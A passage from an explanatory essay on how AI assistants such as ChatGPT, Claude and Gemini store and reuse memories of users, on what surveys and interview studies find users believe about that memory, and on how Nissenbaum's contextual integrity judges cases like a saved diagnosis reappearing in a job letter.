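# What users expect an AI assistant to remember and how to show them

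## How an AI assistant's memory works

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on vast amounts of text until it can continue almost any text it receives. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 the companies have added a memory feature, which saves facts about a person (a job, a diet, a planned trip) and uses them in later conversations, mostly without the person asking. People usually mean this feature when they say that an assistant remembers them. Two other parts of the system also hold information, but they work quite differently.

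### Weights, context and the outside store

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes parametric, contextual and external memory. Parametric memory is what the model retains from training in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It is a lossy compression of the training text. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so telling ChatGPT your name does not change them.

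Contextual memory is the text the model is currently working from, which consists of the conversation so far and anything the company's software has added to it. This text can't be longer than the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. External memory is stored outside the model, in logs, user profiles, documents and search indexes. Software picks items from it and adds them to the prompt, the text that goes to the model.

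When an assistant brings up something from last month, a program has usually added a line such as "the user is vegetarian" to the model's input. The model reads that line much as it reads the user's own message, and the model itself has usually not changed. Lin suggests asking where a product stores information, how it reuses it, and under what policy, instead of asking "does the model remember me?"

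A fact that a user tells ChatGPT could influence the weights of a later model through training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns off the setting for this. ChatGPT doesn't rely on this training to recall details such as a trip the user mentioned in an earlier chat.

### One fact, from write to use

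An assistant's memory starts with a memory write, which creates, changes or deletes a stored item about a user. For example, an assistant might save a July trip to Singapore that someone mentions while asking about luggage. In ChatGPT's original design, memory writes happen during the conversation. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied the exported ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found these writes recorded as "bio-tools" entries, each alongside a user message. In their invented example, a user mentions an age, an occupation and a cognitive symptom, and ChatGPT saves all three without any hint of this in its visible reply.

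The next step is storage. The assistant may save the trip as a sentence in a list, a clause in a longer profile, or an embedding, a string of numbers that lets software search by similarity of meaning. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), plain text inside the prompt is fully transparent but quickly runs out of room. An index of embeddings can handle millions of records, but it can only find the records most similar to a query.

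Retrieval is difficult because a request may not mention the information needed to answer it. In August the same person asks for a take-out place that is still open tonight. The message names no city, so the software has to work out that location matters and then find the right one. Du points out that a user's literal words often make a poor search query: to answer "Why did that crash?", the assistant needs an error log from two sessions ago, not the stored sentence with the most similar wording. Some products avoid the problem by loading everything they have stored at the start of each conversation.

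The last step is memory use, which brings a stored item into a later conversation. The model may mention the item, ignore it, or let it influence the answer without mentioning it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also include a remembered location or diet in the queries it sends to a web search, so the effect can reach beyond the conversation.

Du writes the whole cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

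Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The first describes how memory is used. The model π produces a reply aₜ from the new message xₜ, the current goals gₜ and whatever the retrieval function R finds in the store Mₜ. The second describes how memory is updated. The function U updates the store using the message, the reply, any feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward signal rₜ. In a well-designed system, U summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes, as well as appending.

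The assistant outputs its reply and the new store separately, and a chat window need only show the reply, so a user can miss a write. The equations also form a loop, because what the assistant stores affects its later answers and therefore its later writes. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

A stored item should also have a scope and a provenance. Scope is the set of people, tasks and times for which the assistant may use the item. The Singapore trip is relevant to travel questions until the flight home, but a note that reads "is in Singapore" doesn't include that limit. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and why the assistant is using it now. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told the first testers that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that an entry would last longer than the chat it came from. The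 exported files do preserve the link, which is how Zaman and Hoque could match each entry to its conversation.

### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. The feature stored "saved memories", which were separate entries about the user written during a conversation. OpenAI has given different accounts of what triggered an entry. *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 history of the feature, describes strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. But the 2024 launch post also invited people to "let it pick up details itself". Its example was a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. Zaman and Hoque's analysis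 of logs supports the launch post, as they classify over 95% of entries as unrequested.

Saved memories went stale. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is back home in California, asks for take-out, and receives a list of places open at 5:19 in the morning in Singapore.

In April 2025 OpenAI added background synthesis, a process that reviews many past conversations and rewrites what the assistant has stored about the user. It runs outside the conversation, and the user does not have to say "remember" to trigger it. OpenAI calls this method dreaming. The first version worked alongside saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to replace them. Paying users got it first, and in June 2025 free users received what OpenAI called a lightweight version, which provided only short-term continuity.

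ChatGPT's current memory system, which is based on dreaming, launched on 4 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT now builds a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. Dreaming also updates the profile as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which let it extend dreaming to them.

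ChatGPT can also draw on more sources than before. Depending on plan and region, OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user enters in settings), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT does not search all of these for every reply, but looks for context when it seems likely to improve the answer. Users on the new system get a summary page they can correct, and they can switch back to the old memory list where OpenAI offers the choice.

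A saved memory has a date and comes from a specific message, but a line in a synthesised profile may draw on a dozen conversations and state something the user never said. In Du's example of such consolidation, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system concludes that this person prefers day before month. That conclusion is harmless, but the same mechanism can draw one about someone's health or marriage.

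Repeated rewriting also risks what Du calls summarisation drift, in which each pass drops rare details that are sometimes important. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. That instruction may survive one round of compression but be gone by the third. Keeping a profile up to date requires discarding some details, and users have little way of telling which.

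### Claude, Gemini and agents that keep files

Claude has moved in the opposite direction. It used to synthesise the user's chats every 24 hours and use the result as context in every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* now describes individual topics that Claude saves during the chat, either unprompted or when the user asks. If a user tells Claude this morning that a deadline has moved, the next conversation has the new date. In August 2026 Anthropic was still letting users export their old memory, with a cut-off of 9 September, and a few organisations remain on the old system. Claude can also search past chats on request, a separate function that appears in the conversation as a visible step.

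The scope of memory has also changed. Claude lets people group chats into projects, and in August Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from everything outside it. By late November, Claude could use what it had saved in a project in chats elsewhere, unless the user turned off a setting on that project's page. Someone who knew only the earlier rule would then have been wrong about what Claude could use. OpenAI offers a project-only memory in its healthcare and regulated workspaces that keeps memories from passing into or out of a project.

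Gemini relies less on writing things down and more on looking them up. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that people can type facts into its settings or ask it in a chat to remember something. Gemini also draws on past chats by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Its larger source is the rest of the user's Google account. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Gemini searches Gmail, Photos and other apps when the user asks a question, once the user connects them. A person's emails and photos often exceed the model's window of a million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude, so the system selects and condenses what seems relevant, which Google calls context packing.

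Here, Gemini draws mostly on material that the user created for some other purpose, and it may not save a separate memory that the user could notice. It treats a receipt as information about the user only when it retrieves it. It can also draw the wrong conclusion. Venkatachary concedes that Gemini may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it.

Agents, assistants that work through long tasks with tools, often keep their memory in plain files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with an empty context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, knowledge carries over through instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every session, though the notes load only up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Reece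 (2026), a software developer, observed that OpenAI's agent Codex and another agent, OpenClaw, also keep memory in Markdown, a simple text format that anyone can open and read, and found this "fairly transparent".

Such files are only part of the agent state, which is everything an assistant carries from one step or session to the next, including memories, notes, files and plans. Users also can't tell from reading a file what the agent will do with it. Anthropic cautions that Claude treats the contents as context, not as enforced configuration, and that someone who wants to block an action for certain needs a separate mechanism that runs before the agent uses a tool. Likewise, a chatbot can read "Never mention my ex" in its memory and fail to follow it.

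### What OpenAI counts as good memory

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory against three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. For the first, testers use prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only by recalling something about the user, such as which flash would fit "my" underwater camera. For the second, they check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. For the third, they ask questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

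In 2024, ChatGPT scored 41.5% on recall and 31.4% on preferences using only saved memories, according to The Decoder. The table shows the scores for the two generations of dreaming. The 2025 score for preferences comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*.

| Aim | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: current dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward | 67.9% | 82.8% |
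| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large. The biggest in the past year is in keeping memories up to date, where the old list was weakest. ChatGPT still gets about one in six recall questions wrong, and more than a quarter of those about preferences.

All three scores measure whether ChatGPT correctly uses what it remembers, not whether the user expected it to remember a fact or wanted that fact brought up in this conversation. The recall test rewards correct use of relevant context, so it detects when an assistant forgets the camera, but it isn't designed to detect when one mentions something the user would rather it hadn't. The preference test comes closest, because OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference to respect, but the user states that preference only after ChatGPT has brought up Stan.

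In OpenAI's own showcase example, a user asks for help with a work trip to Singapore and mentions only the month and a few free days. The reply accounts for the user's need for strong air conditioning to sleep and dislike of cramped solo seating. Many travellers would be pleased with that itinerary and others would wonder when they had told ChatGPT how they sleep, but the reply would get the same score either way.

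## What people believe the assistant remembers

People have predictive expectations about what an assistant will remember and normative expectations about what it should or should not remember. The verb "expect" covers both. A father can expect his daughter home by ten because that is her curfew, and also expect her at midnight because she is usually late.

Suppose a programmer asks ChatGPT to tailor her CV to a job at a rival firm. She knows that memory is on and correctly predicts that ChatGPT will save the fact that she is looking for work. She still objects, because she uses the same account at the office and a colleague might see it. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases from 146 American users who had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. They found that people wanted some facts about themselves remembered but not others.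 A user may be content for the assistant to remember a career in tech, they write, but not a search for a new job while still employed.

A wrong prediction about what an assistant remembers need not upset the user. The parent in OpenAI's launch example may not have expected the jellyfish on the birthday card and may love it. Forgetting can also break a norm. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, compared a version that remembered data from a wearable device with one that did not. Both versions received summaries of earlier chats, and users of both wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations. One user wished it "would try to use past conversations to maybe derive patterns of stress".

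A company can correct users' wrong predictions about what the assistant remembers by explaining the product, but users who object to what it saves will keep objecting until the company changes what it saves or they change their minds.

### Four pictures of memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the prompt.) The interviews centred on ChatGPT's memory, though many participants also used other assistants such as Kimi. The researchers sorted the answers into four mental models, or ideas of how the memory works.

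Some participants believed that memory ends with the chat. One said it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". That is a fair description of the context window, and of ChatGPT before 2024, but it leaves out the external store. People who believe this open a new chat to reset the assistant when it gets stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the instruction exists only in the old conversation, but if ChatGPT has saved it as a preference, the new chat may start with the same problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that these users are also more likely to disclose sensitive information because they expect it to be erased when the chat ends. This is plausible, but the interviews didn't measure how much anyone disclosed.

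Others thought of memory as an addition to the model's training data. One participant wondered whether the company took old chats, relabelled them and put them "into its model for training". Saving a memory doesn't change the model's weights, but the belief has some basis, since OpenAI may separately train on chats. The belief leads people to fear that private or company information will become a permanent part of the model and reach other users. It could also lead them to change the wrong setting, since opting out of training doesn't turn memory off. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) recorded the same belief among chatbot users before ChatGPT had a memory, and several thought they had a personalised model of their own.

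Participants with more technical experience tended to describe memory as active summarising. One imagined the software adding the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is roughly what happens within a single chat but not between chats. Another called memory the model's "own summary of the input". A participant in software engineering thought the model analysed the conversation, extracted the points worth keeping and put them in a separate memory, which is close to how ChatGPT writes saved memories. This view is wrong in assuming that the system is good at judging what matters. Zhang and colleagues expect people who think this way to censor themselves, because a system that analyses what they type can also infer what they leave out. One participant voiced this worry, comparing such inference to "running naked", but the interviews don't show people censoring themselves.

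Many participants said they didn't know. "I don't know how it works", one said, and another was unsure that ChatGPT had a memory at all. An AI researcher in the group had never used the feature. Another participant thought it meant uploading a document to teach the assistant a user's preferences. Not knowing how memory works gives a person little basis for choosing a setting. One participant had switched memory on and "never opened the management interface".

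### What the participants wanted from memory

The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed most often named efficiency as a benefit of memory, because an assistant that knows their habits needs less explanation. One liked not having to re-enter everything while working on the same large assignment, and another could leave out definitions they had already given. A few wanted company and hoped the assistant would remember what they had confided. Zhang and colleagues report that companionship often outweighed privacy for these users.

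But they worried about leaks of unpublished research, source code and bank statements. They also worried that profiles could be used for advertising or scam calls, and that someone could combine harmless details, such as a school and a student number, to identify a person.

Most of the protection users described happened before they sent a message. They were willing to let the assistant remember writing conventions, coding formats and textbook material, but withheld identity numbers, bank cards, unpublished papers, political views and permanent home addresses. Some removed identifying details from a text before sending it. One user rejected memory altogether and wanted each task to be independent of the last, and another habitually started from scratch.

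These habits reflect fairly sophisticated norms, often held by people who misunderstood how the assistant's memory worked. One participant wanted the assistant to remember "needed knowledge" but not personal habits or ways of speaking. Users can't enforce that norm by withholding information, because every message they type shows how they write.

Their requests for controls covered the whole life of a memory:

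- At the moment of writing, they wanted to approve or reject an entry, and one wanted to write the entries without any help from the model.
- In storage, they wanted search, editing, automatic categories and timed deletion. One imagined a book with a table of contents.
- When an entry changed, they wanted to know what it had replaced, with a warning if the new information conflicted with the old.
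- At the moment of use, they wanted to choose which memories applied and to see which ones the assistant had drawn on. ChatGPT announced updates, one complained, but not which memory it had used.
- For inferences, they wanted to see what the system had concluded, how confident it was, and a way to delete the conclusion.

One participant wished for something like a browser's incognito window. ChatGPT already has such a mode, called Temporary Chat, so some of what people ask for exists but they haven't found it. Choosing which memories apply to one task is a bigger request, because the existing settings don't allow it and explaining them better wouldn't help.

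### A memory unlike a person's

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets*, also titled *Relational Gains, Privacy Strains*. Participants saw ChatGPT's memory, unlike human memory, as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and without emotion.

Some users overrated ChatGPT's memory in at least two ways. It still fails some of OpenAI's own recall tests, and repeated summarising can lose details. In *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues rated 297 stored items from 55 accounts and judged 11% to be low in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' participants had noticed such failures. One had asked about combustion, and the topic later turned up in unrelated coursework. But a mistaken belief can still guide behaviour, because someone who thinks ChatGPT never forgets has reason to treat a passing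 remark as permanent.

Participants thought memory helped build a relationship with ChatGPT, as it does with people. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that an assistant with memory would be like "someone who knows you" and would bring "a sense of closeness". Not everybody wants this. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) followed 20 people as they built personal websites with ChatGPT, and one of them was happy for it to remember the code but nothing personal, saying "I want it to feel like a machine".

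After learning what ChatGPT remembered about them, most of Chen and colleagues' participants had what communication researchers call a negative expectancy violation, meaning that they had not expected what it kept and did not like it. They asked for memory that was easier to see, access, understand and control.

Reactions were more mixed when 14 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* read their own saved memories. They found most entries accurate, though some were out of date or came from one-off conversations that meant little to them. They were more concerned about whether ChatGPT should have kept the entries at all. One found a date of birth and decided to delete it. Another did not want to stop the collection: "As long as they can personalize, I'm happy".

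*Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment that points the other way. People talked to a chatbot over several sessions, and some of them used a version with memory. Those people did not differ significantly from the control group in how much they regretted what they had shared or how appropriate they found the replies, and the differences were under a tenth of a standard deviation. The two results are compatible if people object mainly to what the assistant stores and seldom to its replies. An experimental chatbot is also a milder case than an account that someone has used for years. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that memory makes most users uneasy in ordinary use.

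### How common these beliefs are

Interviews with 18 or 20 people are useful for discovering beliefs but not for estimating how common they are. If one user in ten holds a belief, a random sample of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). An interviewer can then ask how the belief affects what that person does. Zhang and colleagues connected the belief that memory ends with the chat to the habit of opening a new one in this way, a link that a questionnaire might not have covered.

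These studies can't reliably show how common each belief is. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 15 of the 20 participants knew that information could pass between ChatGPT conversations, and only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Even if those 20 had been a random sample of users, the share who knew that information could carry over might be anywhere between about 53% and 89%. They weren't a random sample, and neither were Zhang and colleagues' participants, who were all between 19 and 27 and mostly had university degrees. About half of U.S. adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), and a population that large won't resemble a group of graduate students. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Western users would be more cautious than their Chinese participants, but they didn't study a Western group.

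Few of the larger surveys ask about memory itself. Ghimire and colleagues surveyed 150 people and concluded that a significant number, including heavy users, didn't know ChatGPT had a memory feature. Most didn't know in detail how to manage it. The 55 respondents who supplied memories were mainly college students, who would probably know more than average.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, a study of how personal accounts change a model's answers. Their questionnaire asked whether people had known about ChatGPT's memory, but the paper doesn't report the replies because its subject is model testing. The replies would also have overstated awareness, because respondents reached the question only after opening their memory settings and counting the entries, when it is easy to say that one already knew.

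The firmest numbers concern a neighbouring subject, what companies do with chats. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used assistants at least monthly. They showed them a mock-up of a setting that stops a company from training on their chats and asked what it would do:

| Expected effect of opting out of training | Share of participants |
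|---|---|
| No future training, but the model keeps what it has already learned | 54% |
| No future training, and the model loses what it has already learned | 36% |
| No effect | 10% |

Nearly half of the participants expected that deleting their chats would also remove what the model had learned from them, immediately or within a few days. In practice, a company can't remove one person's data from a trained model without retraining it, because methods for selective unlearning don't yet work reliably at this scale.

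A third of regular users expected a switch to remove what a model had already learned. This shows that the confusion between stored text and trained weights, which Zhang and colleagues heard in a handful of interviews, is widespread. The answers are not direct evidence of what users believe about saved memories, which a company can delete like any other text.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The company sells a private chatbot, so it had an interest in the result, and its survey also asked about training instead of memory. It is still unclear how many users know that their assistant keeps a memory of them.

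### Beliefs that come true

Changes to the product make mistaken beliefs harder to count, because a researcher has to know which version of the assistant and which plan a person was using before marking an answer wrong. In May 2025, when Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, only paying customers had the version that drew on all their past chats. The belief that ChatGPT drew only on its list of saved memories was therefore correct for free users but wrong for subscribers.

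The table compares some common beliefs with how ChatGPT worked at two dates, for a user with memory switched on.

| Belief | Mid-2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new chat starts from nothing | Wrong about saved memories, right about the rest of the old chat | Wrong, since past chats also feed the memory |
| ChatGPT writes its own summary of the user | Wrong, since it kept separate entries | Right |
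| ChatGPT saves only what the user asks it to | Wrong | Wrong |
| Saving a memory retrains the model | Wrong | Wrong |

The participant who called memory the model's "own summary" gave a description that fits how memory works in 2026 better than how it worked in 2024. The belief that memory ends with the chat has become less accurate each year, and it is the belief most likely to make someone careless. People who learned how ChatGPT worked in 2023 and never checked again still hold this belief, which was reasonable then.

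### Whether better explanations would help

Many people misunderstand memory, and clearer explanations could help some of them. A sentence or two would tell a user that starting a new chat doesn't clear saved memories, or that turning off training doesn't turn off memory. Xu and colleagues heard from people who realised only afterwards that the assistant had retained something, and from others who hadn't thought about storage when they shared information. Some of them might have used Temporary Chat if they had known in time.

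But official explanations have been part of the problem. Around February 2026, Zaman and Hoque found that OpenAI's memory FAQ told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", even though ChatGPT had saved most of the entries they studied without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), another analysis of real accounts, points out that OpenAI's documentation also said ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted. A user who remembered only the FAQ's assurance would have mispredicted what ChatGPT saved.

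People also often don't act on what they know. Of Malki and colleagues' 211 participants, 61 knew that they could opt out of training, but only 15 had done so. This may be partly because they didn't mind, as about three-quarters were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about companies training on their chats. An explanation would do little to change these people's behaviour, and arguably it shouldn't. Some of Xu and colleagues' respondents knew what they wanted to delete but struggled to find it in a long list, while others did nothing because they doubted that any action would work.

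The larger difficulty is that explaining an assistant's memory helps users predict what it will remember but doesn't change their views on what it should remember. Chen and colleagues' participants became unhappy when they learned what ChatGPT held. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training on their conversations. Even after a perfectly clear explanation, some users who had been surprised would still object, like the programmer with the CV, but they would be better off because they could delete the entry or use another account.

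None of these studies compared the predictions of users who were given an explanation with those of users who weren't, so the size of the benefit is unknown. I would guess that general explanations help less than specific ones, if only because a user who reads "ChatGPT may save useful details" still doesn't know that it has saved their date of birth.

Users also have to trust an explanation for it to help. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants knew the app let users delete a memory but remained "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database". Several of Xu and colleagues' respondents had deleted something, or asked the assistant to forget it, and still wondered whether it was "truly gone". They had no way to check, and a clearer help page would only have been another statement from the company they doubted.

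## How contextual integrity judges a memory

Some users object to a memory they had correctly predicted, and others are pleased by one they never expected. Deciding which objections are justified requires an account of what a privacy violation is. Many researchers who study language models use contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that anyone who gathers or passes on personal information must do so in a way that suits the context and follows its norms. Patients, for example, expect a doctor to share their records with a specialist when necessary, but not to sell them to a marketing company.

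### Five parameters

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. She uses "flow" neutrally to mean information passing from one party to another, and she does not generally favor secrecy over sharing.

A flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or family life. Each context has its own roles, activities and purposes. Its entrenched norms are the ones people already live by, written or not. For instance, colleagues don't usually ask about each other's salaries, but landlords expect tenants to give details of their finances.

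A fully stated norm has five parameters. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, illustrates them with a bank that obtains a mortgage applicant's credit report:

- The subject is the person the information is about (the applicant).
- The sender passes it on (the credit bureau).
- The recipient gets it (the bank).
- The type of information is what it concerns (the contents of a credit report).
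- The transmission principle is the condition under which it flows (the applicant has signed a waiver).

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. A person walking down a street can see the people who see her, but she can't see whoever is watching through a video camera. Nissenbaum argues that the camera has removed the reciprocity, so it can't be defended just by saying that she was in public.

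All five parameters matter. If we know only that a bank has a woman's credit report, we can't tell whether anything is wrong, because the bank might have obtained it with a waiver or bought it from a thief.

### When a new flow may break an old norm

A flow that breaks an entrenched norm counts at first as a violation, but the new practice may still be better. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the old norm because it probably reflects a settled compromise between competing interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since some norms survive because they suit the powerful.

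She then compares the old and new practices by who gains and who loses, by wider values such as fairness and political freedom, and by how well each practice serves the purposes of the context itself. Her theory differs most from other accounts of privacy in this third comparison. Medical confidentiality, for example, spares patients embarrassment, but it also serves the purposes of medicine, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, putting their own health and other people's at risk. The same purposes can also justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor must report an infectious disease to public health officials.

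This second stage is important because an assistant's memory is a new practice. Without the second stage, the theory would rule out every new practice, including the jellyfish birthday card.

### A diagnosis and a job letter

Ruth, an invented user, tells an assistant in March that she has been diagnosed with depression and asks whether her antidepressant could be keeping her awake. The assistant answers and saves the line "Has depression; takes sertraline." In April she asks it for a cover letter for an office manager job, and the draft includes the sentence "Living with depression has taught me patience."

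The diagnosis has made up to four journeys.

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to assistant | Ruth, as a patient | Ruth | The assistant, as a source of health information | Diagnosis and drug | To answer this question |
| Chat to store | Ruth, as a patient | The assistant | The company's standing file on Ruth | Diagnosis and drug, without the question | For any later task, until someone deletes it |
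| Store to later chat | Ruth, as a job applicant | The company's file | The assistant, as a letter writer | Diagnosis | Automatically, without asking Ruth |
| Later chat to employer | Ruth, as a job applicant | Ruth, through the letter | The employer | Diagnosis, as a fact about a candidate | If the candidate chooses |

Ruth's original question is an appropriate flow, since the assistant needs to know about the drug and her condition to give a useful answer.

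The letter to the employer is appropriate if Ruth chose to disclose her diagnosis in it, because job applicants normally decide for themselves whether to mention an illness. If she reads the sentence about her diagnosis and keeps it, she has made that choice. If she sends the letter without noticing the sentence, the employer learns of a diagnosis she didn't choose to reveal, and she can't take it back.

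Even if she notices the sentence and deletes it, so the employer learns nothing, her diagnosis has still turned up in a task where it didn't belong, as if her pharmacist had phoned her careers adviser. The clearest violation is therefore the flow from the memory store to the later chat. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about a similar case, in which an assistant uses something from a health chat while drafting an email to a colleague. They call this contextual migration.

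A sceptic could object that saving a memory involves no flow, because Nissenbaum defines a flow as information passing between parties, and one company runs both the chat and the memory store. One answer is that her theory identifies recipients by their roles. A doctor who also sits on a hiring committee has two roles, and shouldn't bring what she learns from patients to the committee. This reasoning works well enough for an assistant that gives health information in March and writes letters in April, though it is hard to describe a database as a recipient with a role.

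A simpler answer is to add a sixth parameter for how the information is used. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to do this. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" that it might be necessary, partly because one company can acquire another's data by buying the company. With a use parameter, Ruth's case no longer depends on whether a store and a chat are separate parties, because the company received her diagnosis for one use and put it to another.

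### Secrecy, control, consent and purpose

On Nissenbaum's view, Ruth gave up no privacy by asking a health question. If privacy means secrecy, however, she gave some up in March, when she typed the diagnosis, and the flow from the store to the letter revealed nothing the company didn't already know. On that view, every useful answer also trades some privacy for convenience.

Nissenbaum treats control over one's information as just one possible transmission principle. It is the right one for the letter to the employer, where the candidate should decide, but it can't explain why a doctor may report an infection against the patient's wishes. If privacy meant control, whether a memory violated it would depend on the available settings, and a company could say that Ruth was in control throughout because she could have deleted the entry.

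Consent has a similar weakness. If Ruth accepted terms of service that mention memory, a purely procedural view would treat that as sufficient consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that such notices can ever work, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that covers every flow is too long to read, and a short one leaves out the details that would have changed the reader's mind. Patients sign surgical consent forms they only half understand because they trust medical training, licensing and professional codes. Online, she argues, users have only the agreement to rely on.

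Purpose limitation is the legal idea closest to contextual integrity. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. But the organisation chooses the purpose, so Nissenbaum calls purpose specification a wild card. She quotes the telecoms company AT&T arguing that businesses should be free to name broad purposes such as "for marketing purposes". In an example from KC and colleagues, a chatbot's stated purpose is "personalised assistance", which covers reusing saved notes. That purpose would also cover Ruth's letter. Contextual integrity takes its limits from the norms of health care and hiring, which a company can't rewrite in its terms of service.

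### Whether saving alone can be a violation

If the assistant had saved Ruth's diagnosis and never used it, would that have wronged her? The argument that it would runs as follows:

1. A flow is appropriate only if it fits the governing norm on all five parameters.
2. The norm for a question like Ruth's allows the recipient to use her diagnosis to answer that question.
3. Saving the diagnosis in a general memory makes it available for every later task.
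4. Saving therefore changes the transmission principle from one task to all tasks.
5. Ruth did not ask for that change, and no other norm permits it.
6. The change does not serve people's interests, wider values or the purposes of health advice better than the old norm did.
7. Saving the diagnosis is therefore a violation, even if the assistant never uses it.

The most doubtful step is the claim that the norm covers only one question. Doctors and pharmacists keep records, and a doctor who forgot a diagnosis after each appointment would be a bad one. A more plausible norm allows the recipient to keep the diagnosis for Ruth's care. The argument still holds under this norm, because going from health questions to all tasks still changes the transmission principle. But the conclusion is narrower, since the company may save the diagnosis if it limits the entry's scope to health.

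Whether a saved fact is available for every task depends on the product. It isn't if Ruth asks her question in a Temporary Chat or in a project that keeps its memory separate. What she has agreed to also matters. If she had typed "I have depression, keep that in mind whatever I ask you", she would have chosen the wider scope herself. Leaving a default setting on is much weaker permission, particularly when the setting is described only as saving useful details.

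The comparison of old and new practices is harder to settle. A general memory saves Ruth from explaining herself again and might get her a gentler travel itinerary or a warning about alcohol. Limiting the entry to health would keep most of those benefits, though perhaps not the gentler itinerary. A general memory also risks more episodes like the letter, and people who expect a diagnosis to resurface elsewhere may leave it out and get worse advice about their medicines. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees withheld some personal details, but the interviews don't show them withholding medical facts, so this last effect remains a plausible prediction.

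Saving a fact can violate contextual integrity, but often it doesn't. For example, people tell hosts, waiters and colleagues that they are vegetarian, so the norms for sharing that fact are loose and a general memory hardly changes them.

Nissenbaum's theory defines a privacy violation by how information flows, whether or not damage follows, so saving a line in a database can be a violation even if the line is never used. To illustrate, she would distinguish between ten people glancing into a shopping cart on ten occasions and one party recording and storing its contents every time. Anyone who thinks a wrong requires damage will reject this conclusion, and the theory offers no neutral way to persuade them. Even on Nissenbaum's view, saving the line seems a smaller wrong than the letter, and objectionable mainly for what it makes possible.

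### Which context an assistant belongs to

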